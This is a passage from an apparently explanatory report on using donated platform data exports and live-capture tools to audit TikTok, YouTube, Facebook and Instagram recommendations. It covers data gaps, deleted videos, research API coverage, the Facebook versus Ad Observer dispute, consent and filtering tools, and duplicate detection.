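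Nobody outside TikTok knows what decides the length. None of the three platforms' exports includes the retention period, so a donor can't tell whether the company deleted the older entries or left them out of the export. Ten people per country are enough to show that lengths differ but too few to estimate how often they do.

A donor with 455 days of history contributes two and a half times as many days as one with 180, and the earliest months of a pooled dataset come entirely from donors with long files. A trend over the whole period could then reflect a change in who is in the data. Instagram's exports cover a much shorter window, which varied from 6 to 13 days even for the same account. A study of a two-month election campaign would therefore need several exports from each donor, and a team that collected them every two weeks would sometimes find a gap of a week between them.

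Researchers can spot some gaps only when they pool many files. Zannettou and colleagues found two months in which none of their donors had a recorded like, and no record of shares before 28 July 2021. In one person's file, two months without likes would look like a change of habit. Because every donor had the same gap, the team suspected a fault in TikTok's logging.

### Files that change without notice

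Karnam and colleagues examined exports from late 2024, and any of the fields may have changed since. TikTok had just added an "Activity Summary" to its export, with counts of the videos a user had commented on, shared or watched to the end. Changes can also make exports more useful for audits. Hase and colleagues report that early Facebook and Twitter exports left out what users had been shown, and that later ones included it.

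Platforms rarely announce changes to their data exports. In one of the twelve projects that Hase and colleagues reviewed, Google began supplying different file formats during data collection and did not reply when the researchers asked how to fix the problem. Carrière's *Volatility of data download packages* compared repeated downloads and found that the structure of TikTok's file stayed the same while its contents changed. Facebook and Instagram exports were less stable. Changing the language setting altered the values in a Facebook file, and deleting one post altered its structure.

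A donation tool finds the data by looking for particular file and field names. *Individual digital traces*, a tutorial on analysing exports, locates Instagram's list of viewed posts in a folder of advertising information, where few people would think to look. It also warns that its own code may stop working. If a tool doesn't recognise a renamed file, it may report an empty history for someone who used the platform every day. Researchers can reduce this risk by requesting their own exports just before recruitment, in each language their donors use, and again while the study is running.

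### From links to videos

A list of TikTok links can show how much someone watched and when. To find out what they watched, researchers have to retrieve each video's metadata, such as its caption, author, length and date. Wedel's *Augmenting Data Download Packages* calls the export with this metadata added an "augmented" package and recommends the approach for any platform whose export holds too little to answer the research question.

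Zannettou and colleagues used an unofficial program that opened each video's public page and copied the metadata. Their donors had watched 4,938,805 different videos between July 2020 and February 2022. The program ran from January to March 2022 and recovered metadata for 4,122,038 of them, or 83.4%. The uploader or TikTok had deleted the others, or the account had become private. The program recovered metadata for at least 70% of each donor's videos, with a median of 90%. The team took this as evidence that no donor had made up a viewing history to get paid, since invented links would not have matched real videos.

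The view and share counts that the program collected also date from early 2022. A video with two million views by then might have had two thousand when TikTok recommended it to a donor. Researchers therefore can't use counts collected months later to tell whether the algorithm favours videos that are already popular.

### Why deleted videos bias the results

The 17% loss matters mainly because it isn't random. Platforms delete videos that break their rules, and these are often the ones an auditor of harmful content is looking for. Suppose a donor watched 1,000 videos, 50 of them harmful, and half of the harmful videos and 16% of the others are gone by the time researchers look them up. The researchers would find 25 harmful videos among the remaining 823 and estimate that harmful content made up 3% of the donor's viewing instead of 5%.

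The researchers couldn't correct this figure, because they wouldn't know what the 177 missing videos were. The true share could be anywhere from 2.5%, if none of those videos was harmful, to about 20%, if all of them were. A modest amount of missing data can leave that much uncertainty when the content being measured is rare.

Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, measured how quickly recommended posts disappear. They set up a sock puppet account that interacted mainly with political content and recorded everything in its TikTok For You feed from 8 January to 25 February 2025, around Germany's federal election. By 4 March, 23% of the videos were no longer available. Of the political videos, 54% were still online, compared with 79% of the rest. At each of three checks, at least 32% of the missing videos had passed 100,000 plays.

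The difference between political and other videos is large, but it has two weaknesses as evidence about moderation. Bekavac and Mayer could not tell why videos had disappeared, and campaigners may have removed some of their own after the election. Judging by their percentages, only about a tenth of the videos were political, so the comparison also relies on a small group of political videos from one account's feed. Whatever the cause, a team that looked up donors' links in March would have underestimated how much political content the donors saw in January.

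When a video is deleted, a TikTok history may keep the link to it, so researchers can still count it as missing. On YouTube, the entry can disappear from the export, as it did in the tests by Karnam and colleagues, and researchers with a single export cannot tell that it ever existed.

### How much the research interfaces cover

Researchers can get the metadata from a platform's official research interface instead of copying it from public pages. In *TikTok's Research API*, Entrena-Serrano, Degeling and colleagues (2025) tested this with about 260,000 links from donated histories. The interface at first returned nothing for 70,239 of them, without explanation, so the team also checked the public pages.

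About 36% of the missing videos were deleted, private or visible only to friends. Repeated requests recovered another 18%. Some videos had been missed because the team requested them in batches of 100, and a batch containing deleted videos could fail to return some that were still public. Anyone could watch the remaining 46% on TikTok, but the interface did not return them. These videos made up one in eight of all the donated links.

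Some of these videos are missing because the interface excludes videos from Canada, as TikTok's documentation states. The interface also left out almost 10,000 advertisements and TikTok's own announcements, including a video by its chief executive with more than 30 million views. The team could not explain the rest. The missing advertisements are a particular problem for donation studies because TikTok doesn't label advertisements in the watch history. A team relying on the interface would see only a link with no metadata, as it would for a deleted video.

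Bekavac and Mayer compared the research interfaces with the feeds of their sock puppets. Researchers could retrieve about 75% of the posts from TikTok's For You feed and about 50% of those from Instagram's Explore feed. The TikTok figure is close to the result for donated links, where Entrena-Serrano and colleagues still had no metadata for about 22% after all their attempts, including links to deleted and private videos.

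The Instagram figure is largely out of date. For much of the study, Meta gave full access only to posts from accounts with at least 25,000 followers, which excluded 49% of the posts the sock puppet had seen. Meta lowered the threshold to 1,000 followers in November 2024 and to 100 a year later. Bekavac and Mayer calculate that the newest threshold would exclude only 2.5% of the same posts, although other restrictions remain. Meta's interface does not let researchers look up a post by its link or original ID, and Instagram's watch history doesn't contain the link. Auditors therefore often can't identify the post a donor saw, even though they can identify the account that posted it.

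For the posts that researchers could retrieve, the interfaces supplied 17% of the metadata fields that TikTok sends to a user's browser and 42% of those that Instagram sends. These percentages are rough, because the TikTok comparison dates from 2023, the Instagram one rests on a single post, and many of the missing fields may be of no interest. But some, judging by their names, record content warnings, fact-checks or reduced distribution, which would help explain why a post did or did not spread. Donation doesn't fill this gap. *The Great Data Standoff* (2025), in a table of data for studying election interference on TikTok, lists neither moderation decisions nor the characteristics TikTok detects in videos as available through the interfaces or through donation.

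The official route also worsens the bias from deleted videos. TikTok requires researchers to refresh their data at least every 30 days and to delete anything the interface no longer returns. A team that retrieved a harmful video's metadata before TikTok took the video down would then have to delete the metadata.

Donated links identify the exact videos to look for. Searching by topic is less dependable. *WhichTok?* (Jeon, Moy and colleagues, 2026) compared TikTok's research interface with two scraping tools during August 2025. Searches for the same hashtags and keywords returned substantially different videos depending on the tool, and the tools agreed well only when searching for a named user's videos. To find out whether donors saw more election videos than TikTok's overall supply would suggest, an auditor first has to estimate that supply, and the estimate will depend partly on the tool.

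### What researchers want platforms to change

In all twelve projects that Hase and colleagues reviewed, researchers did not know whether the exports were complete. Most of the teams were in Western Europe and the reviewers were describing their own work, so the review is more useful for identifying practical problems than for estimating how common they are.

Platforms should offer a single, permanent link where any user can request their data, with a machine-readable format as the default and at least 30 days to download the file. They should also publish a description of every field, including how they measure it, and give 30 days' notice of changes. Such descriptions would have helped researchers with a Google export in which a donor appeared to have travelled 200 kilometres on foot in half an hour. Google's software had guessed the mode of travel, and the researchers couldn't correct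 the error because they didn't know how it made the guess.

Hase and colleagues' request for complete data would help audits most, because it covers the feeds themselves and whether the platform recommended each item. How much of this the right of access already requires depends on what the companies store. Karnam and colleagues drafted a fuller watch-history entry that adds viewing time, the percentage watched and the user's device, but it still doesn't record how the video reached the user. Survey participants generally preferred the researchers' designs to the platforms' own.

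Hase and colleagues also want users to be able to authorise researchers to collect specified data directly from the platform, such as a record of what a user was shown over a set period. Donors would then not need to download their data, a step that Article 6(9) of the DMA could also remove. Researchers could also look up videos soon after the donor saw them, before many had disappeared.

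## Recording feeds as users see them

If YouTube's homepage shows a user twenty videos and they click on one, their data export lists only that one. Live capture can record all twenty, because a program copies the page while it is on the user's screen. Most of these programs are browser extensions, which can read and alter the pages a browser displays. Others are desktop or phone apps.

### From the screen to the researchers

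Suppose Mara installs an extension and opens YouTube. The extension first has to find the feed. It can search the finished page, which the browser stores as a tree of nested elements, for the elements that contain videos, and search again when Mara scrolls and YouTube adds more. Or it can read the network response, the data that YouTube's server sends to the browser before anything appears.

Network data usually arrive in labelled fields, which a program can read more easily than a page layout, and may include details the page doesn't display. But the server can send more items than the user reaches, so the extension has to check which items entered the visible part of the window. Otherwise, it will count videos that Mara never scrolled down to.

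For each item, the extension then extracts the link, the author, the position on the page and any label, such as "sponsored". It discards personal details such as friends' names and comments, and uploads the rest. With invented values, part of Mara's record might look like this:

```
time       position   video          label       clicked
21:14:05   1          election A     none        no
21:14:05   2          gardening B    sponsored   no
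21:14:05   3          gardening C    none        yes
```

Researchers can use such a record to count how often YouTube recommended election videos that she ignored, and to see how near the top it placed them.

Some tools, like the extension in the 2017 German Google project, open pages on the donor's behalf instead of recording the donor's own browsing. Researchers can then compare the same pages at the same times without learning what donors do privately. However, the donor may never have looked at the feed that the platform produced for their account at that moment. The platform may also log the tool's visits as the donor's own.

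An extension can change a feed as well as record it. *Reranking Social Media Feeds*, a technical guide from 2024, describes extensions that intercept posts and reorder them in real time without the platform's involvement, so researchers can run experiments on people's actual feeds.

### Drawbacks of live capture

Desktop extensions exclude people who use only a phone, and they also miss other donors' phone use. Tracking Exposed told donors in its 2022 *Data donation for activists and researcher* that its TikTok extension had no effect on the mobile app. Recommendations may also differ between laptops and phones, so a team can't assume that a donor's desktop feed matches their phone feed.

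Requiring people to install software also narrows the sample. Clément Henin, who researches how to explain algorithms, told AlgorithmWatch that only auditing enthusiasts would accept a browser plug-in, and that he considered data exports more ethical.

Strong privacy protection can also limit the analysis. Tracking Exposed said it anonymised donations so thoroughly that it could not link two records from the same person. It could study which videos TikTok recommended across all donors, but not how one donor's feed changed.

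Like the tools that read exports, extensions can break when a platform renames something, and researchers may mistake the missing data for a real fall in the number of advertisements or political posts. Platforms often test several designs on different users at once, so an extension can work for some donors but not others.

Donors know the tool is running and may behave differently because of it. If Mara avoids videos she finds embarrassing, YouTube receives different signals from her and may change what it recommends. Her caution would then affect her feed as well as the record of her clicks. An export is less affected by this problem because most of its data usually predates the invitation to the study.

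### Screenshots and screen recordings

A browser extension can't read the contents of a phone app, but a screen recorder can save what the app displays. The recorder takes a screenshot every few seconds or records continuous video, and text-recognition software then extracts the captions, account names and labels. Researchers can use this text to identify a post, although a screenshot rarely contains the post's link.

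Taking screenshots at intervals can undercount the videos a user skips. Suppose a recorder takes one every five seconds while a user sees 100 videos, skipping 50 after two seconds and watching 50 for twenty seconds. It catches every watched video but has only a 40% chance of catching each skipped one. On average, the researchers would have 50 watched videos and 20 skipped ones, and would conclude that the user skipped 29% of the feed instead of half. Continuous recording avoids this bias but produces much larger files and captures more private material.

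Screenshots can capture anything on the screen, including messages and bank details. *Behavior Latticing* (2026), which used screenshots to infer people's motivations rather than to audit a feed, included some safeguards. Participants could pause the recording and delete images before the researchers processed them. Text-recognition software on participants' own devices also searched each image for words related to sensitive subjects such as finance and healthcare.

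An audit would have to adapt these safeguards. If a filter removed every screenshot that mentioned healthcare, a study of medical misinformation would lose many of the posts it needed. Pausing the recording also leaves gaps, and people are most likely to pause when they are looking at something unusual or private.

### Comparing what donors receive

The main live-capture projects differ in what their tools recorded.

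| Project | Period | Participants | What the tool recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Google donation | Five weeks analysed in 2017 | More than 1,500 donors | Results of 16 fixed searches |
| AlgorithmWatch's Instagram study | March 2020 to July 2021 | About 1,500 volunteers | Posts in their Instagram feeds |
| Citizen Browser | 2020 to 2021 | 2,315 paid panellists by June 2021 | Facebook feeds, suggested groups and pages |
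| RegretsReporter, first study | July 2020 to May 2021 | 1,662 volunteers who sent reports | YouTube videos they regretted watching |
| DataSkop's election project | July to August 2021 | 5,096 donations | YouTube recommendations and search results |
| National Internet Observatory | Since November 2022 | About 10,000 in total | Web pages, search results and phone use |

In the Google project, donors' search results differed more for parties than for politicians. Krafft and colleagues took every pair of donors who had searched for the same term at the same time and counted the links that both had received. For the seven parties, pairs shared on average between 4.7 and 7.0 of eight or nine ordinary results.

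When two donors searched for the Greens, their results differed by about three links on average, but by only one after the team removed clearly regional links, such as those to local branches. Even that remaining difference may not be due to personalisation, since other settings also affect searches.

The team found one such setting by examining donors with unusual results. Some donors in Germany received English-language pages, and their lists closely resembled those of donors abroad. The researchers produced similar results by changing the search language in a Google account. The language setting was therefore a likely explanation, unrelated to the donors' political interests, though the researchers could not rule out other causes.

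The extension worked only while a donor's browser was open. On a typical weekday, 450 to 550 people contributed results, although thousands had installed it.

DataSkop, a project led by AlgorithmWatch, later examined YouTube before another German election. According to AlgorithmWatch's *DataSkop*, the project aimed to find out how users' watch histories influenced recommendations and search results. Volunteers could donate data from 15 July to 25 August 2021, using software that ran on computers but not on phones.

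Kayser-Bril, in *YouTube cleaned its ‘news’ section… with content from Axel Springer*, reported from the first findings that the conservative outlet *Die Welt* dominated YouTube's news section. This is useful evidence of what donors were likely to see there, but it doesn't establish that YouTube favoured the outlet's politics, because a publisher that uploads more news videos gives the system more to recommend.

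For its second campaign, launched in January 2023, DataSkop switched from live capture to data exports. AlgorithmWatch's *What does TikTok know about you?* describes an app that automatically requested users' TikTok data and notified them when it was ready, usually after three or four days. Users could explore charts of their activity before deciding whether to donate the data. Exports let the team study TikTok use on phones, which the YouTube tool could not have recorded, but TikTok's files had gaps.

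### Testing Facebook's promise about political groups

Citizen Browser provided the clearest test of a recommender among these projects. The Markup, an American non-profit newsroom, built a desktop app and paid more than 1,000 people to install it (*How We Built a Facebook Inspector*, 2021). Panellists signed in to Facebook once, in a separate browser that the app controlled. One to three times a day, the app opened Facebook's homepage and its pages of suggestions, and saved the page code and a screenshot. It didn't track panellists' own activity on Facebook.

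The app uploaded these files with personal details still in them. Software on The Markup's servers then deleted names, comments, photos and other identifying material, and kept shared links, advertisements and suggested groups and pages. The Markup says that no person saw panellists' raw data and that the system deleted it after a month. It also hired a security company, Trail of Bits, to check the app and servers.

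In October 2020, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified to Congress that the company had stopped recommending political groups. The company repeated the promise after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. The Markup's *Facebook Said It Would Stop Pushing Users to Join Partisan Political Groups* (2021) checked the promise against the groups Facebook recommended to more than 1,900 panellists in December 2020. Of the 100 groups recommended most often, 12 were political. For panellists who had voted for Donald Trump, almost a quarter of the top 100 were political, including five of the top ten.

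The panel did not represent the country well. About 95% of the people The Markup approached did not join, and only 28% of panellists had voted for Trump, compared with 47% of voters. But the main finding doesn't depend on a representative sample, because Facebook had promised to stop these recommendations altogether and repeated examples were enough to show that it had not.

The comparison between groups of voters is less reliable. The Markup found no political groups among the top 100 for people who had not voted, but the sample included only about 116 such people, judging by the published percentages. A political group that Facebook recommended to three or four of them could have missed the list. Trump voters might also have received more political suggestions because of groups they had already joined, and The Markup acknowledged that it could not determine why Facebook recommended any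 particular item.

Internal documents later partly explained the problem. According to The Markup's *Leaked Facebook Documents Reveal How Company Failed on Election Promise* (2021), Facebook began investigating the day the findings appeared. Employees found that the company updated its list of political groups continuously, but some recommendation systems refreshed their copies only every 24 to 48 hours.

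Facebook also judged whether a group was political by its content from the last seven days. A group that had posted nothing political for a week could leave the list and become eligible for recommendation again. Employees attributed almost 90% of the views of political recommendations to groups moving on and off the list. The Markup had classified groups by their names, descriptions, rules and posts, so it could recognise an obviously political group that Facebook's filter missed.

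Facebook's own staff found the same problem, which is unusually strong confirmation for an outside audit. Both datasets also showed the recommendations almost disappearing after Facebook intervened. But they came back, and between February and June 2021 just under a third of the 2,315 panellists received a recommendation for a political group. A single data donation at the start of the year would have missed this reversal.

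### Judging recommendations on Instagram and YouTube

AlgorithmWatch recorded the posts in volunteers' Instagram feeds. It concluded that Instagram probably encouraged people to post pictures showing their bodies in particular ways, and that politicians were likely to reach more people if their posts contained no text. Facebook, which owned Instagram, denied both claims. According to AlgorithmWatch's summary, the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* also analysed thousands of donations and found that far-right posts appeared higher in users' timelines.

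AlgorithmWatch said it could not precisely audit Instagram's algorithm. A post might rank high because the volunteer had shown interest in its author, because other users had reacted to it, or because the algorithm generally favored that type of content. Yet the group later wrote in *Facebook's gutting of CrowdTangle* that its project had shown that Instagram favored right-wing content. Its earlier, more cautious wording fits the evidence better.

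Mozilla's RegretsReporter browser extension let volunteers report YouTube videos they regretted watching. Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets* counts 37,380 installations and 3,362 reports from 1,662 people in 91 countries. With research assistants from the University of Exeter, Mozilla assessed the videos against YouTube's rules. Misinformation was the most common category among the videos Mozilla judged should not be on YouTube or should not be recommended.

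Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets Report* found that YouTube had recommended 71% of the reported videos, and concluded that "the algorithm is the problem". The percentage alone can't support that conclusion. If recommendations also accounted for 71% of everything the volunteers watched, recommended videos would be no more likely to cause regret than the rest.

According to Mozilla's *News Byte*, volunteers were 40% more likely to report recommended videos than videos they had searched for. But people usually know what they are looking for when they search, so they may be less likely to regret the result. Fewer than 5% of the people who installed the extension sent any report, and those who did may have been unusually critical of YouTube. The study is good evidence that YouTube recommended some harmful videos, but it can't show how common they were. Mozilla later ran a randomised test of whether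 YouTube's user controls worked.

### Projects collecting data in 2026

The National Internet Observatory, based at Northeastern University in the United States, was still collecting data in 2026. That April, its *For Researchers* page listed 2,000 to 3,000 active participants. The Observatory maintains a panel, and outside academics can apply to analyse the panel's data on secure university computers. Unlike Citizen Browser, it did not begin with one platform or one claim to test.

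According to the National Internet Observatory's presentation, its desktop extension records which pages people visit and saves copies of pages from services including YouTube, Google, Amazon and Twitter. On phones, the project collects network data, some app content, the names of apps, how often people open them and how long they use them. It offers apps for Android and iOS and pays participants who use one for at least 30 days.

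Phone data matter because records of what people see on their phones are even rarer than other records of what they see online, as the National Internet Observatory's *Beyond APIs* notes. But app names and times alone would show only that a donor spent an hour on TikTok. An auditor needs the content shown in the app to find out what TikTok recommended during that hour.

By April, the Observatory was offering researchers data on web browsing and on Google and Bing searches, including the results, advertisements and AI summaries people received. It planned to add data on mobile app use and social media. Researchers could already use the search data to audit what search engines show different people, but they would need the later releases to audit a phone feed.

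Researchers can also set up their own panels. *GESIS Surf* (2026) describes an open-source browser extension and supporting server software for recording web browsing over long periods. Other teams can reuse and adapt the extension's code instead of building their own, but they still have to recruit donors and write code to interpret each platform's pages.

The older projects in the table had finished collecting the data described here. AlgorithmWatch ended its Instagram study because of a dispute with Facebook.

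### Facebook's action against donation projects

The right of access requires a company to provide an export, but not to allow an extension that reads its pages. Facebook's terms prohibited automated data collection without permission, and the company applied them to tools that users had installed voluntarily.

One such tool was Ad Observer, an extension from New York University (NYU) that collected the political advertisements Facebook showed to volunteers, along with information about how advertisers had targeted them. Its creators included Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy. Two weeks before the 2020 US election, Facebook demanded that they stop using it and take down their earlier results. On 3 August 2021, the company disabled their accounts.

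Clark (2021), a product director at Facebook, set out the company's case in *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People's Privacy*. He wrote that the extension collected usernames, links to profiles and advertising information that was not always public, gathered data about people who had not installed it or agreed to take part, and evaded Facebook's systems for detecting scraping. Facebook had warned the researchers before the launch and offered them a dataset on election advertising, which they declined.

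One user's consent doesn't automatically cover the other people in that user's feed. Facebook had particular reason to take this seriously after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which an app obtained data about its users' friends. But Clark did not say whose information Ad Observer had collected, so the claim is hard to assess.

Mozilla reviewed the Ad Observer extension's code twice before recommending it. It reported in *Why Facebook's claims about the Ad Observer are wrong* that the extension collected advertisements and their targeting details, but no personal posts or information about friends. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Warner (2021), senators cited independent researchers who had confirmed that the extension collected nothing outside the frame of an advertisement. The senators asked Facebook for evidence that the extension had exposed anyone who had not consented.

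Clark also wrote that Facebook had acted in line with its privacy programme under an order from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Samuel Levine, who headed the FTC's consumer protection bureau, replied that the order allowed exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. He called the suggestion that the order had required Facebook's action "inaccurate" and noted that the company had since corrected it. He did not say whether the researchers had broken Facebook's terms, explaining that the FTC did not resolve individual disputes of that kind.

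The timing made the researchers suspicious. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which was representing them, says in *Researchers, Knight Institute Call on Facebook to Reinstate Researchers’ Accounts* that Facebook acted hours after Edelson told the company that the team was studying disinformation around the Capitol attack. By Clark's account, the dispute had begun a year earlier, so Facebook may have had a longstanding objection and still chosen that moment to enforce it.

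Facebook raised similar objections to AlgorithmWatch's Instagram study. In May 2021 it told the group that the study broke Facebook's terms and that the data collection violated the GDPR, because volunteers' feeds contained pictures from people who had not agreed to take part. Facebook said it would move to "more formal engagement" if they could not resolve the matter.

AlgorithmWatch replied that volunteers were only sharing what Instagram had already shown them, and that its server deleted other people's data on arrival. Deletion limits the harm, but the data still left the volunteer's device, so filtering it there would have answered this part of Facebook's objection more fully. AlgorithmWatch closed the project on 13 July 2021, saying it couldn't risk a court case against a company worth a trillion dollars. A Facebook spokesperson told the Daily Caller News Foundation, "We did not threaten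 to sue them."

AlgorithmWatch also argued that researchers should not rely on data supplied by Facebook. It pointed out that almost half of the British advertisements in the company's public library had disappeared days before the UK's 2019 election. Researchers therefore need an independent way to check what the company gives them.

Ad Observer kept working after Facebook disabled the NYU accounts, because it ran in volunteers' browsers. But the following month, both it and Citizen Browser began collecting less data. The Markup's *Facebook Rolls Out News Feed Change That Blocks Watchdogs from Gathering Data* (2021) traced the drop to extra code in accessibility features, which help screen readers interpret a page for visually impaired users. Ad Observer had used those features to identify sponsored posts.

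Facebook said that none of its changes were meant to block the research projects. The new code also interfered with ad blockers, which suggests another possible motive. Edelson's team worked around the change and resumed collecting data at normal levels. Mozilla's add-on directory lists an update to Ad Observer as late as November 2022.

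## Recruiting donors, obtaining consent and filtering the data

Facebook's objection about other people's consent also applies to data exports, since Mara's TikTok file contains messages from friends who have never heard of the study. Researchers therefore need a procedure that collects her viewing history without the messages and is simple enough for her to finish.

Zannettou and colleagues built a system called Social Media Donator for their TikTok study. Before recruiting anyone, they submitted details of the data fields, filtering method, consent form and advertisements to ethics committees at Saarland University and the University of Washington, and obtained their approval.

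### Recruitment

The team looked for donors in January and February 2022 by sharing a tweet, which Twitter displayed about 64,500 times, and spending about $8.50 a day on Facebook advertisements. The advertisements targeted US adults whom Facebook had tagged as interested in TikTok, but anyone could use the donation page, and about half of the donors lived in Africa. The team advises researchers who want donors from one country to restrict access by IP address, which shows roughly where a device is.

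Wedel and Ohme (2026), in *Longitudinal Data Donation Behavior and Data Omission across Four Social Media Platforms*, recruited through a German survey panel instead. They asked 2,318 users of TikTok, YouTube, Facebook or Instagram which platforms' data they would donate, then sent each willing person to a page that requested only that data. Because everyone had completed a survey first, the researchers also knew the age, education and political leaning of the people who declined, information that recruiting through advertisements does not provide.

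*Maximizing Data Yield* reports that asking for data only at the end of a survey often produces few donations. Its experiment, with over 2,000 members of a German panel, compares this approach with mentioning data donation in the initial invitation. The earlier mention gives people a fairer idea of what they are joining.

### The Berlin election drive

The Weizenbaum Institute, a research centre in Berlin, recruited donors directly from the public before the city's state election on 20 September 2026 for its project "Dein Feed, Deine Wahl" ("Your feed, your choice" or "your election"). In a press release on 8 September, *Was sehen Berliner:innen vor der Wahl auf TikTok?* (2026), it invited TikTok users in Berlin, Saxony-Anhalt and Mecklenburg-Vorpommern to donate data so that researchers could study which political videos reached them.

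The institute already had public view counts. Since 1 July, videos from the Greens' accounts in Berlin had received more than 6 million views, those from the Social Democrats about 4 million, and those from the far-right AfD about 640,000. But view counts don't show who watched. Many of the Greens' views could have come from people outside Berlin, or from a small group who saw many of the party's videos. With donated histories, researchers can count how many donors received each party's videos and how often.

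On 13 September, visitors to a democracy festival in Berlin could donate their data there and receive a personal analysis of their TikTok feed as a thank-you. This offer gives people little reason to donate twice, but it appeals most to those who are already curious about their feeds. Festival visitors are also likely to be more interested in politics than most TikTok users, and their feeds may reflect that.

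A file donated that day could not cover the last week of the campaign. The institute planned another donation day for 31 October in Halle, in Saxony-Anhalt. TikTok's histories usually go back months, so donors there could still supply the missing week, although some of the videos would have disappeared by then. More than 900 TikTok users had donated data for the institute's study of Germany's 2025 federal election.

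### Requesting and downloading the file

Donors need to know what the study is for and what their file contains before they request it. Boeschoten and colleagues recommend step-by-step instructions in the donor's own language and 24-hour assistance during data collection. The instructions also have to cover small choices that can ruin a donation, such as the file format. TikTok offers the file as readable text or as JSON, a structured format that programs can process more easily.

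Instagram typically takes several hours to several days to prepare a file, so donors have to come back for it. Boeschoten and colleagues therefore advise researchers to send reminders.

Garimella found a way for YouTube users to donate their data without having to return for the export when it is ready. The donor asks Google to save the export to their Google Drive and gives the researchers' app access to the drive. The app checks the drive periodically, collects the file when it appears, and then removes its own access. This makes donation much easier on a phone, but the donor has to let an outside app into their cloud storage and can't filter the file on their own device first.

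### Filtering the file and choosing what to share

With Social Media Donator, donors opened the downloaded file on the donation page. A local filtering program then removed private messages, profile details, IP addresses, uploaded videos, purchases, device information and account status. People who did not trust the page could download the same program as a script and run it offline. This option mainly helps donors who can read code or know someone who can.

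Donors then chose which of the remaining fields to share. Only the viewing history was compulsory, and they received $5 for it. They could also share ten optional fields, including likes, searches, shares, comments and followed accounts. Each paid $1, except comments, which paid $1 for the times alone or $2 for the times and the text. An optional survey paid another $4, for a maximum of $20.

The page explained each field with examples and described how the team planned to use it. It also warned donors about fields that might identify them. For example, a donor's search history could reveal who they were if they had looked for videos of a relative's small sports team.

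Donors agreed to share each optional field in at least 95% of cases. The rate was lowest for searches, at 95%, and next lowest for followers, at 96%. Donors most often withheld the fields with warnings, which suggests that some read the warnings and acted on them. But these figures cover only people who completed a donation, so they leave out anyone who saw the list and closed the page.

### Where errors can enter

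In Boeschoten and colleagues' framework, data is processed on the donor's device before the donor is asked for consent. Mara can therefore decide based on the actual data that would leave her device, instead of agreeing in advance to a description of it. The framework also includes the errors that can arise in this process, and the main ones for a TikTok study are below.

| Error | How it could arise |
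|---|---|
| Coverage error | The researchers recruit through schools and miss teenagers who do not attend one |
| Nonresponse error | An invited person declines to take part |
| Compliance error | Someone agrees, but never requests the file or gives up during the wait |
| Extraction error | The program overlooks a file that contains part of the viewing history |
| Consent error | The donor sees the extracted data and withholds some or all of it |
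| Algorithmic error | Software labels a cookery video as political |
| Integration error | The researchers match a viewing history to the wrong survey answers |

Consent errors are hard to correct because people may withhold their data for reasons related to what the auditor wants to measure. If people whose feeds are full of extremist videos tend to decline, the donated feeds will look too moderate. Boeschoten and colleagues recommend surveying everyone invited, so that researchers can at least compare the people who donate with those who don't.

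Local processing makes extraction errors harder to fix. During the second round of Wedel and Ohme's study, Facebook changed the structure of its export, and the researchers' program failed to extract usable data from an unknown number of files. A team that holds the complete files can correct its program and run it again, but with local processing the original files never leave the donors' devices, so the researchers would have to ask each donor to repeat the donation.

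### Port, OSD2F and the Data Donation Module

Researchers can adapt the open-source tools Port, OSD2F and the Data Donation Module to different platforms instead of building a system like Social Media Donator from scratch.

With Port, researchers write a Python script that runs in the donor's browser. In *Port*, Boeschoten, de Schipper and colleagues (2023) give the example of a script that reduces a Google location history to the distance and time travelled each month by each mode of transport. Donors see the result as a table and can delete rows before clicking "Yes, donate" or "No". Researchers learn that a donor deleted something, but not what. The script can do almost anything with the donor's file, so donors' privacy depends heavily on how carefully researchers write the script.

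OSD2F works from a list of the files and fields that researchers want. Donors can inspect the extracted entries and deselect individual ones, a feature that Port later adopted. According to uvacw's *OSD2F*, the tool's code repository, its makers archived it in May 2024, no longer provide security updates and recommend Port instead. An outdated donation site could expose the files people upload. The current version of Port, described in D3I's *The Data Donation Task*, works with a research platform called Next, which handles storage and study administration.

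Researchers set up the Data Donation Module through a graphical interface. Data Donation Lab's *Data Donation Module* explains that the tool processes files on the donor's device and sends data only after explicit consent. UZH's *Documentation for Researchers*, the tool's manual, says that donors can open the data protection statement at any stage. Researchers can also encrypt a project with a password, but the software does not save it, so they lose the data if they lose the password.

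In *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data*, Zhao, Magu and colleagues (2026) compare these tools with their own system, CANDOR. With CANDOR, donors choose platforms, types of data and dates, then upload the file to a server that removes identifying details.

| Tool | Where processing happens | What the donor sees and controls |
|---|---|---|
| Port | In the donor's browser | Tables of extracted entries, with the option to delete rows |
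| OSD2F | Partly on the donor's device, with optional further anonymisation on the server | Extracted entries, with the option to deselect them |
| Data Donation Module | In the donor's browser | The filtered data, followed by a request for consent |
| Social Media Donator | In the donor's browser, or offline with a script | A list of fields with explanations, warnings and payments |
| CANDOR | On the research institution's server | A choice of platforms, data types and dates, but no routine review of single entries |

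Zhao and colleagues defend server processing because some research needs the content itself. The length and timing of a message can't show whether it was supportive or hostile, so a program that deletes the text also deletes what the researchers want to study. This argument is strong for private conversations but weaker for most audits of TikTok's feed, where researchers can look up the public videos from the donated links.

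CANDOR records what each donor chose to share, so researchers can tell whether the donor withheld a missing field or the platform left it out. Other tools could usefully copy this feature.

### Checking for duplicates

Paying donors gave some people a reason to cheat. Zannettou and colleagues found that some people donated the same file under several email addresses, or used TikTok for a few more days and then donated again. Others opened new accounts, watched a few videos and tried to donate those histories.

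To find repeated files, the system compared every pair of donations using Jaccard similarity. For two sets *A* and *B*, this is the number of items in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them:

*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

If one history contains videos 1 to 5 and another contains videos 2 to 6, they share four of six distinct videos, so their similarity is 4/6, or about 0.67. Scores range from 0 for histories with no videos in common to 1 for identical histories.

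The system scored the similarity of two donations' video links and viewing times separately. If either score was above 0.2, the researchers examined both donations manually. They rejected 31 duplicates, all with a similarity of at least 0.9, which saved $571 in payments. The large gap between 0.2 and 0.9 suggests that they were unlikely to mistake two people with similar tastes for one.

The check would work less well in a study that recruited for many months. Suppose every file covers the latest 180 days and a donor watches the same number of videos each day. If they donate again after *d* days, the two files share 180 − *d* days out of a total of 180 + *d*, so the similarity is (180 − *d*)/(180 + *d*). After 120 days this falls to 0.2, and the system would no longer flag the second donation. The check also cannot detect a person who donates from two accounts.

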